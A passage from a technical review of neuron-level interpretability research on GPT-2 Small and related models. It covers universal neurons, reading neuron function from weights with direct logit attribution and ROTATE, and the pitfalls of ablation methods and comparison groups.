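The team found previous-token neurons by chance. One neuron seemed to depend entirely on whether the previous token contained a comma, so they shifted all their labels along by one token and reran the tests. They found many more such neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. An MLP processes each token position separately, so attention must first have copied the previous token's identity forward.

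Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token is. The team found them with a method from *Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis applied it to OPT, a family of models that use ReLU. The method computes the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the token's position, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Position neurons cluster in layers 0 to 2, although the model could have stored the same patterns in the vector it learns for each position.

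Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and they occur at every depth. Semantic neurons, the last family, respond to a topic or kind of text. Examples include a neuron for medical writing, three for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that activate throughout non-English text. No simple rule identifies a topic, so the team used the Pile's labels for each text's source, plus topics they named by hand. They expect that these labels missed many neurons a person could interpret.

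Nearly all universal neurons in the later layers are easier to describe by which tokens they make more or less likely than by what activates them. A few instead adjust the model's confidence.

The families are good evidence that many recurring neurons have recognisable triggers. They are weaker evidence that recurrence makes a neuron interpretable, because the team looked for families among the universal neurons. A stricter test would mix universal neurons with others from the same layers and assess them all, using people or the same automatic tests, without revealing which were universal.

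### Near-duplicates and the removal of single neurons

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. The team counted 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. This seemed wasteful to them at first, since one neuron with larger output weights could replace several.

Weight decay is one possible reason. Suppose a neuron's input weights have squared length A and its output weights have squared length B. Splitting it into k identical copies, each with 1/k of the output weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged but changes the weight decay penalty from A + B to kA + B/k. Two copies have a lower penalty than one only if B is more than twice A, so weight decay favours duplicates only of neurons whose output weights are large relative to their input weights.

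Gurnee and colleagues list four other possibilities:

- Dropout, which randomly blanks values during training, might reward spare copies. In these models, however, it acts on the MLP's output and not on the neurons.
- Some duplicates may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
- The duplicates may agree on common triggers but differ on rare ones.
- Each duplicate may make its own errors, so that their combined output is more reliable than any one of them.

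Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which counts in favour of the last two.

Removing a single neuron can be a misleading test of its importance if the model contains near-duplicates of it. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of the right token, which leads its only serious rival by 5, giving a loss of 0.007. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 4.5 and raises the loss by only 0.004, so each neuron looks unimportant when tested alone, and the ten separate effects add up to just 0.04. Removing all ten together cuts the lead to zero and raises the loss by 0.69, about 16 times as much. Researchers can avoid this problem by first using correlations within the same model to find a neuron's near-duplicates, then removing the whole group together.

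### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the same five Stanford models to study when universal neurons appear and whether they matter to predictions. They recorded activations on 5 million tokens in snapshots from after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps. They again used model a as the reference.

| Training steps | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
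|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16% from Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues compared model a with one other model at a time and averaged the four resulting shares. A neuron with a close match in only one other run therefore adds to their figure. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 also roughly doubles the share, a much larger change than 200,000 steps of training produce.

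Most of the growth happened before 200,000 steps. The share at the first snapshot was already 83% of the share at the last, so most of it developed in the first quarter of training, before the study begins. Stanford's 610 snapshots per model would allow a closer look at that period.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at the next. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers but lower in layers 3 to 5. Only about one neuron in twenty was universal at any time, so chance would give a rate of about 5%. This strong persistence does not quite show that a neuron kept the same function, since its triggers could change and it could still match a neuron in the other model.

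### The claim that the other 95% barely matter

Nandan and colleagues then set neurons to zero and measured the loss and the KL divergence from the original predictions. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially. They report that zeroing all the non-universal ones produced "minimal change across all checkpoints and models".

Taken literally, this means that removing about 34,800 of the 36,864 neurons at once, leaving roughly 175 per layer, does little harm. That is hard to believe, because those neurons hold about 53 million parameters, or 43% of the model, and weight decay steadily shrinks weights that do nothing to lower the loss. The activation statistics from Gurnee and colleagues make it even harder to believe. Universal neurons are off most of the time, while the others are active more often, so zeroing the others should remove much of the MLPs' output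 at nearly every token.

The paper is unclear about which neurons made up the comparison group. Its method section mentions "control (non-universal) neurons", which could mean a sample, while the results and appendix refer to all non-universal neurons. The text gives no count of the neurons removed, the damage is shown only in graphs, and the paper links to no code. It seems more likely that the control group was smaller than described, or that there was a programming error, than that GPT-2 Small hardly uses 95% of its neurons. The models are public, so anyone could check by zeroing the non-universal neurons and comparing the loss with that of the intact model and of a model with every neuron zeroed.

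Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons one layer at a time and found that doing so in the first layer did far more damage than in any other. They infer that these neurons carry critical low-level information. The single-token neurons in the early layers of GPT-2 Medium fit that idea, but the first layer's position alone could produce much of the effect. Every later layer reads the first layer's output, so an error there can spread through eleven more layers. The number of universal neurons may also vary between layers, and zeroing more of them should do more damage.

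A fair control would therefore match the number of universal neurons in each layer. If layer 0 has 300 universal neurons, the control removes 300 random non-universal neurons from layer 0, and so on through layer 11. Repeating the random draw perhaps a hundred times would show how much the damage varies by chance, and so whether removing universal neurons does more damage than removing the same number of ordinary ones.

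Removing the universal neurons might do more damage than removing others only because the universal neurons have larger weights. Zeroing a neuron removes a vector whose average squared length is E[a²] × ‖w_out‖², where a is the neuron's activation, so a second control could also match neurons on that quantity. Any remaining excess damage would be harder to attribute to size. Duplicates would still be a problem, because removing all the universal neurons removes whole groups of near-copies together, while removing a random sample of the others would usually leave part of each group in place.

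## Reading a neuron's function from its weights

Zeroing a neuron can show that it matters without showing what it does. Its input and output weights are more direct evidence of its function, and reading them doesn't require running any text through the model. Each set of weights is a vector of 768 numbers, which people can't interpret until they translate it, usually into tokens from the model's vocabulary.

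### Direct logit attribution

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a model, and found that the result was a readable guess at the next token. This method, the logit lens, works better in later layers than in earlier ones, according to *Backward Lens* (2024). Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to what a single component adds to the stream. If a neuron's activation is a and the final LayerNorm divides the stream by s, the neuron's direct contribution is

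change in logits = (a / s) × W_U w_out

where W_U is the unembedding, with LayerNorm's learned scale multiplied in. The product W_U w_out contains one number for each vocabulary token. An active neuron raises the logits of tokens with positive numbers and lowers those of tokens with negative ones.

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries and the vocabulary only five tokens. The table shows W_U w_out for three neurons with different output weights.

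| Token | Unembedding vector | Neuron A, weights (1, 0) | Neuron B, weights (−1, 0) | Neuron C, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " 1969" | (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| "1969" | (2, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| " dog" | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| " ran" | (−0.1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| "ing" | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Neuron A raises the logits of both year tokens, neuron B lowers them, and neuron C raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others. If neuron A has an activation of 3 and LayerNorm divides by 6, it adds 1 to the logit of each year token. If every token starts with a probability of 0.2, the combined probability of the two year tokens rises from 0.40 to 0.64. The logit of " dog" rises by 0.05, but its probability falls to 0.12 because the logits of the year tokens rise more.

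Since only the differences between logits matter, Gurnee and colleagues centre the unembedding first, so that each neuron's effects average zero over the vocabulary.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The three toy neurons correspond to three kinds that Gurnee and colleagues found in a retrained GPT-2 Medium. Prediction neurons raise a set of related tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One example raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years. Suppression neurons lower a set of related tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One example divides tokens by whether they begin with a space.

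Nobody has to read the lists to sort neurons this way. With z for a token's effect, μ for the average effect and σ for the standard deviation, the shape of the list can be summarised by its variance σ² and two further statistics:

skew = average of (z − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative when they are mostly decreases. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have effects far larger than the rest. Idealised neurons acting on GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have the following values.

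| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 300 tokens by 1 | 0.006 | 12.8 | 166 |
| Lowers 300 tokens by 1 | 0.006 | −12.8 | 166 |
| Raises half the tokens by 0.5, lowers the rest by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell curve | any | 0 | 3 |

Real neurons have less extreme values, because they also move the other tokens a little.

The team computed these statistics for every neuron in all five retrainings of GPT-2 Medium, using the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and each token's unembedding vector. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the model, followed by a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern is nearly the same in all five models. Partition neurons also occur among the universal neurons of the later layers, but the team does not describe how common they are at each depth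 in comparable detail.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its initial token vectors and its unembedding, so a neuron that writes something like "this token is a year" for later layers to use might look as if it were predicting a year. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and got largely the same results. They did not publish this analysis for GPT-2 Small. The pattern probably holds there too, and checking would be easy.

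Some neurons lower the scores of years yet are most active just before years, which seems odd. The team suggests that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and so keep the model from predicting one too confidently. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens, and their separate errors might partly cancel. This account would modify an earlier view, from Mor Geva and colleagues, that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. It fits the weights and activations well, but the team did not remove the neurons to see whether the model's confidence about years got worse.

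### Neurons that turn attention heads down

A neuron can also matter by changing how a later attention head behaves. For each token, a head scores that token and all the earlier ones, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up vectors from those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the first token of the text, which is a special marker in these experiments. The vector a head takes from this token is the same for every text and usually small. In the median head of the retrained GPT-2 Medium, the average vector from other tokens is 19.4 times as long.

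Gurnee and colleagues think that attending to the first token is a way of switching a head off. If its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weight left for all the other tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the head's output shrinks to roughly a fifth of its former size. To find neurons that might cause this, they used the way a head computes its scores. It multiplies the current token's residual stream by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and takes the dot product of the query with a key vector from each token it can attend to. A neuron's effect on the score of the first token is therefore proportional to

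score = (W_Q w_out) · k_first

where k_first is the first token's key and w_out is scaled to length one. A positive score suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative one that it turns the head up. The score is only a heuristic, since it ignores the keys of all the other tokens. A neuron that raised the head's score for every token equally would have no effect on the weights.

The team tested the predictions with path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution along only one route through the model. They took the layer 4 neuron that scored highest for head 0 of layer 5 (4.3594) and removed its output from that head's input at the current token. They did this at random tokens in the second half of each text, because heads behave differently when there is little text to attend to. Removing the neuron's positive activations reduced the head's attention to the first token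 and made its output larger, as predicted. They show five more pairs of neurons and heads in later layers.

This is better evidence than a token list, because the weights predicted the direction of a change that the team then measured. But it covers only six chosen pairs in GPT-2 Medium. The experiment also measured nothing past the head's output, so it doesn't show how much these neurons affect the model's predictions.

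### Context neurons in GPT-2 Small's first layer

Input weights are harder to interpret than output weights because a neuron's input comes from the residual stream, which earlier parts of the model have changed. The first layer is the easiest place to try, because its attention heads take only token and position vectors as input. Much of what reaches its neurons can therefore be worked out in advance. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, did this for the original GPT-2 Small.

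Gibson approximates the weight that a first-layer head gives to token i as

weight on token i = pos_i × content_i / Σ_j (pos_j × content_j)

Here pos_i is the weight the head would give to position i if all the tokens were identical, and content_i depends on which token is there. For the six heads in the study (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), this approximation typically misplaces only about 5% of the attention.

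The denominator depends on the whole text, which makes it awkward to work with, but it varies little for these six heads. They spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so their denominators are averages over many tokens. If tokens were independent draws, the denominator's variance would be the variance of content multiplied by the sum of the squared pos values. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, the denominator's standard deviation would be about 4% of the standard deviation of a single token's content, compared with 45% for a head that attends evenly to five.

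Gibson therefore measured the denominators once, on a single "calibration text", and treated them as constants. The six heads also have similar positional preferences, so one set of pos values can stand in for all of them. Their combined contribution to the input of neuron j is then approximately a weighted count of words:

contribution to neuron j ≈ Σ_i pos_i × c_j(token i)

The number c_j(t) is fixed for each vocabulary token t, so it can be computed for all 50,257 tokens without searching a corpus. Gibson kept neurons whose 20th-largest absolute value of c_j(t) passed a threshold, then had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label them from their top 50 tokens. The labels include astronomy, racing, software debugging and legal language. All the experiments together took under ten minutes on one modest GPU.

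The main example is neuron 0.704, which Gibson describes as separating Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre", "behaviour", "London" and "NHS" push it up, while "favor", "center", "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball" push it down. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so its description can't be an accident of that text. This avoids the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

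To test the approximation, Gibson ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText and measured the six heads' actual contributions. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation that high would leave about 10% unexplained if the predictions had no consistent error in level or scale, but Gibson mentions a small systematic bias in some neurons. Errors are larger in texts with unusual numbers of common words such as "the". For a neuron that responds to religious text, the method consistently underestimated the contribution from the Bible.

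These results are good, but they are medians, and Gibson gives no separate figure for 0.704. On British text, Gibson plots neuron 0.300, which has the same token list. The test also covers only what six heads contribute to a neuron's input when the current token is "the". Whether the neuron activates also depends on its bias, the other heads and the current token itself.

The label for 0.704 is less certain than the arithmetic. Given the same top tokens, DeepSeek-R1 called them "UK Culture and Governance", which fits "BBC" and "Liverpool" better than a label about spelling does. Testing the neuron on an article about Texas written with British spelling would help to distinguish between the two labels. It is also unknown how often the labels are right, because DeepSeek-R1 was prompted to leave out neurons with too many odd tokens and any neurons it found offensive.

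### Separating the meanings mixed in one neuron

A single token list is least useful for a polysemantic neuron, whose output weights may combine several sets of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate these sets with a method called ROTATE. It relies on the observation that neurons other researchers had already linked to single concepts tend to have high kurtosis over the vocabulary. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

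ROTATE starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token effects) + 1 − cos(v, w)

Kurtosis here has 3 subtracted, so a normal distribution scores zero. The first term rewards vectors that act strongly on a few tokens, the rest keeps v close to the neuron's real weights, and λ sets the balance. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each result is a "vocabulary channel" meant to capture one of the neuron's meanings.

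The team tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and two of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in these models have an extra set of input weights that acts as a gate, and the team used these gate weights in its tests of what activates a neuron. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron activated significantly more on the sentences that fit.

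| Measure | ROTATE | Sparse-autoencoder features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed the sentence test | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Activating texts matched to the right description out of five | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better than the alternatives in every layer tested, but the sentence test looks lenient. At a 5% significance level, only about 5% of unrelated descriptions should pass, and the random baseline was far higher. The sentences probably differed in other ways that affected the neurons.

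Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. Removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on others. This result follows partly from the method, because they assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product with the neuron's input, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that dot product. The agreement between four runs from different random starting points is more reassuring. Matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 across runs.

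The channels' token lists are very different from the neuron's own. Across 20 Gemma neurons, the median rank of a channel's top tokens in the neuron's own list was 122,302 out of 256,000, about the same as for random tokens. The team takes this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens a plain list would miss. But the lists alone aren't enough to tell whether a channel belongs to the neuron, so the evidence for the method has to come from the activation tests. Nobody has yet reported those tests for GPT-2 Small, although ROTATE can be applied to its simpler neurons.

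### When a token list misleads

Even a vector of random numbers has a list of top tokens. If its effects on the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary follow a bell curve, the top token will typically be about four standard deviations above the average. Related tokens also tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so several may appear together at the top and suggest a theme.

The list also doesn't show the size of the effect. Dividing a neuron's output weights by 100 would nearly eliminate its effect on the logits but leave the token order, skew and kurtosis unchanged. A list is therefore more informative alongside the actual change in logits at typical activations and lists from random vectors.

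Avrahamy and colleagues give some direct evidence of how poor plain lists can be. On 20 Gemma neurons, they took the top 50 tokens of the gate weights as one channel, hid them, took the next 50, and so on. Only 10% of these channels passed the sentence test, fewer than in the random baseline. This shows that going further down a list is a bad way to find a neuron's other meanings. It is a harsh test of the first list, though, because the later lists contain lower-ranked tokens, and it concerns input weights.

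Direct logit attribution also treats the LayerNorm divisor s as fixed, though a neuron can change it, and some last-layer neurons act mostly by doing so. For neurons in earlier layers, the larger omission is what later layers do with their output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer model in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote. If a neuron adds 2 to a logit and a later component removes 1.5 of it, attribution gives their effects as +2 and −1.5, though together they add only 0.5. *InversionView* (2024) adds that when a component works mainly through later ones, its direct effect on the logits may be a side effect with no role in the prediction.

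Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT2-small-a, nearly all of the neurons that activate most often have input and output weights pointing in almost opposite directions. When such a neuron activates, it reduces the part of the residual stream that it was responding to. The researchers could not explain why.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found the same opposition, usually weaker, in 83% of the neurons in three 405-million-parameter models they trained. They also measured how much each neuron changed the logits when it activated. Only about one in twelve moved them by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the others passed their output to neurons in later layers. About three fifths of a neuron's contribution remained after four layers, and a fifth after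 twelve, relative to what would have remained if the layers in between had not altered it.

The cut-off of a quarter is arbitrary, and many small effects can add up to a large one. Still, Oh and colleagues conclude that token lists describe only that one neuron in twelve. If GPT-2 Small is similar, the lists will mostly be poor guides to what neurons in its early and middle layers do. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later layer can alter a neuron's output, and once s is known, the list gives the neuron's exact direct effect.

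## Removing a neuron and measuring the damage

Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation while the model runs, so that the rest of the model no longer gets the neuron's information about the text. If predictions get worse, the model was relying on the neuron in some way. The apparent damage depends on which value replaces the activation, which tokens this is done on, and which number is reported. Each of these choices can change the apparent damage several times over.

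### What to put in place of the activation

Researchers replace an ablated neuron's activation in at least six ways. The table shows them for two invented neurons, each recorded on ten tokens. One is usually off, with an activation of −0.1 on nine tokens and 4 on the tenth. The other is usually on, with an activation of 2 on eight tokens and −0.1 on two. In the table, a is the neuron's activation and ā is its average.

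| Ablation | Replacement | Usually-off neuron | Usually-on neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | ā | 0.31 | 1.58 |
| Clipped mean | the smaller of a and ā | the 4 becomes 0.31, the rest stay | each 2 becomes 1.58, the rest stay |
| Resample | a from another input | usually −0.1, sometimes 4 | usually 2, sometimes −0.1 |
| Peak | the most common value | −0.1 | 2 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | found by search | found by search |

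Peak ablation comes from Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the middle of the fullest one. Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and uses the constant

c* = the c that minimises the average of D(original prediction, prediction with a set to c)

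where D measures how far the prediction moves. If the damage grew with the square of the change in activation, c* would be the mean. If it grew in proportion to the change, c* would be the median, which is −0.1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second. Real damage follows neither rule exactly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

Zero seems like the natural way to switch something off, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value to the model. How much this matters depends on the neuron. For any constant c, the average squared change in the activation is

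average of (a − c)² = Var(a) + (ā − c)²

For the usually-off neuron, this gives similar values of 1.51 with mean ablation and 1.61 with zero ablation. For the usually-on neuron, it gives 0.71 with mean ablation and 3.20 with zero ablation. Zero ablation is equivalent to mean ablation followed by subtracting the constant ā × w_out from the layer's output at every token. The rest of the model was trained with that constant present, so most of the 3.20 comes from removing it rather than from losing the information the neuron carries.

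Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, recorded the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and found that neuron 11.2 has an activation above 0.1 on 78.3% of them. Setting this neuron to zero on every token removes its information, but it also puts the model in a state that normally occurs on about one token in five.

Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes, as it does for both invented neurons. A resampled activation is always realistic by itself, but it may be inconsistent with the other neurons' activations on the current text. Resampling also produces an average squared change of 2 Var(a), twice that of mean ablation.

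### How much the replacement matters

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement value. The replacement may make the model treat the text as a different text, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must be spoofing. Resampling from an unrelated input can't do less damage than the best constant, because its damage is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the minimum.

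One experiment in GPT-2 Small ablated whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, one at a time, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
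|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as ablation with the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. The ranking of components also changed, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to find the important ones. The gaps may be smaller for a single neuron, because replacing one number can disrupt the model less than replacing a whole layer's output.

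Optimal ablation can also miss important neurons on narrow tasks. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every test sentence because it signals that a name should come next. The best constant is then 3, so the ablation does no damage and the neuron looks useless. Mean ablation fails in the same way if the average comes from the test sentences. Both methods measure only how much the model needs the neuron's variation within the chosen text.

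Pochinkov and colleagues compared the simpler methods in four other models by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons (the values inside an attention layer just before its output matrix). OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden words, and ViT classifies images. The accuracies below are with half of the neurons ablated.

| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
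|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resample (best version tried) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, but several of the differences were within the variation between the three random selections. With 90% of neurons ablated, RoBERTa was more accurate under zero ablation than under peak ablation. Resampling clearly did the most damage, partly because the replacement activations for text came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

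Zero ablation did more damage than resampling in the first study and less in the second. One possible reason, based on the formulas, is that resampling changes an activation more than zeroing does whenever Var(a) is larger than ā². This is true of activations centred near zero, as they are for most of these attention neurons. GELU neurons are less symmetric, so results for attention neurons may not apply to them. Some conclusions hold with more than one ablation method. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied seven models and zeroed the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most to a point of grammar. Accuracy on that point fell by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% when they zeroed random units. Mean ablation of the chosen units also did more damage than mean ablation of random ones.

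The choice of replacement value can determine whether an effect looks large. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the same language-related neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual values and by 6.2 with mean values. The paper's stated reason for preferring counterfactual values is that mean values can push a model into unfamiliar states. But a counterfactual value comes from an alternative input and may push the model toward the wrong answer, which would account for part of the 19.6-point drop. Both figures depend on the replacement value as well as the neurons' importance, so readers need to know which value was used.

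### Which tokens to ablate

Most studies ablate a neuron at every token. Some skip the first token, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested narrative neurons. Others ablate only where the neuron is strongly active or where the text has a certain property. Balogh, for example, removed GPT-2 Small's whole last MLP layer on two groups of tokens, and perplexity rose by 43.3% in one group and 10.1% in the other.

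A neuron in layer 11, the last layer, affects only the prediction at its own token, so a researcher can ablate it at every token in one run and then average the damage over any subset of tokens. In earlier layers, attention carries the effects of an ablation forward to later tokens. Ablating neuron 5.100 at every token therefore damages a given prediction both through the change at that token and through the changes at earlier tokens. Ablating it only at that token leaves the earlier ones intact.

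Testing a neuron only on the tokens where removing it does the most harm makes its effect easier to see but also inflates it, because any neuron would look important on tokens chosen this way. A fair comparison tests each of the other neurons on its own most affected tokens.

### Which number to report

Perplexity is a poor measure for neurons that are useful only occasionally. Suppose a neuron lowers the loss by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on 1% of tokens and does nothing elsewhere. Ablating it raises the average loss by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Since perplexity is e raised to the average loss, it grows by a factor of e^0.005, or about 0.5%. On the test set where Thomas measured a loss of 3.500 for GPT-2 Small, perplexity would go from 33.1 to 33.3. The effect on the 1% of tokens is substantial, since the model gives them 1.65 times as much probability with the neuron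 as without it.

Perplexity also hides changes that cancel. The table compares three invented neurons.

| Change in loss when ablated | Average change | Average absolute change | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.5 on 1% of tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 | +0.5% |
| B: +0.5 on 1% of tokens, −0.5 on another 1% | 0 | 0.010 | none |
| C: +0.01 on half of tokens, −0.01 on the rest | 0 | 0.010 | none |

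Neuron B greatly affects 2% of predictions, but perplexity doesn't reflect this at all. The average absolute change, which Stolfo and colleagues use, captures the effect but can't separate B from C, whose effects might be noise. It also doesn't show whether a neuron helps the model overall. Because it is above zero for almost any ablation, it means little without values from other neurons for comparison. Reporting both averages, along with the change on the most affected 1% of tokens, would distinguish all three neurons.

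A few tokens with very high losses can make the average loss overstate the damage. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm whose average loss on the Pile was 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused the high average, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens.

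Accuracy loses even more information. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that GPT-2 Small scored 0% on simple addition and 99.5% on copying a repeated sequence of words. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and near 100% the model can become much less confident without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall in both cases.

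### Overwriting the right number

The study began when Huang audited an existing program for ablating GPT-2 Small's attention heads and found a bug. The program zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, but by that point the layer's output matrix has already mixed all twelve heads together, so the program removed part of every head's output. On the copying task, the effects it gave for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and its five most important heads included none of the correct five.

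The same mistake is possible with MLP neurons. The 3,072 activations exist only between GELU and W_out, and the layer returns 768 numbers. A program that overwrites entry 704 of the returned vector runs without an error, but it ablates a coordinate of the residual stream instead of neuron 704. For an index above 767, some ways of writing the code change nothing and give no error, so the neuron appears to have no effect. Setting the number just before GELU to zero works for zero ablation, because GELU(0) is 0, but setting it to its average is wrong for mean ablation, because GELU of the average input isn't the average activation. Huang's program now checks that the ablation changes only the intended values and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

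### Comparison groups

Judging whether a 0.002-nat rise in loss is large for a GPT-2 Small neuron requires ablating other neurons in the same way. Stolfo and colleagues compared six last-layer neurons with 100 random ones. A good comparison group also matches the tested neurons in layer, firing rate and how much they add to the residual stream. Firing rate matters because a neuron that is active on most tokens has more chances to affect predictions.

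The size of a component's weights can account for most of the apparent effect of removing it. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that ablating one attention head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similar output weights. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified a small set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal makes the model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights made performance worse but didn't cause a collapse, so weight size doesn't explain the collapse.

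Matching on size can also hide a neuron's importance, since weight decay makes large weights a sign that a neuron is useful. A large neuron may be important even if ablating it does no more damage than ablating other large neurons. That result gives no evidence, though, that its importance is related to its label.

Firing rates matter most for claims about which neurons are active together. Balogh reports that neuron 11.2123 is almost never active at the same time as any of seven usually-on neurons, with an average exclusivity score of 95.8%. Of 1,000 random groups, each with seven often-active neurons and one rarely active one, 220 scored higher. The score is unremarkable by itself, but other parts of the pattern were much rarer among the random groups.

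The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen neurons do more damage than all B random groups, the p-value is the smallest possible, 1/(B + 1), which is 0.17 for five groups, 0.048 for 20 and 0.001 for 1,000. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used five groups and acknowledges that this is too few for a proper test. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared sets of neurons for 16 concepts with 320 random sets each. By the end of training, 8 of the 16 did more damage than every random set. A few random sets happened to include neurons critical to the model, so the spread of the random results kept growing as the study drew more sets. Counting how many random sets do more damage is therefore safer than reporting an effect in standard deviations.

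Another comparison is an untrained network of the same design. Balogh repeated the analysis of activations on GPT-2 Small with random weights, and the pattern disappeared, so it came from training and not from GELU or the layout of the MLP. This control is less useful for ablation damage, because an untrained model already has a loss of about ln 50,257, or 10.8. Removing a neuron can hardly raise that loss, so almost any trained neuron would pass the test.

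Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts, not single tokens. Tokens from one article share a topic and a style, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 tokens from different articles. If the changes in loss at two tokens of the same text have a correlation of r, and each text has m tokens, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

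1 + (m − 1) r

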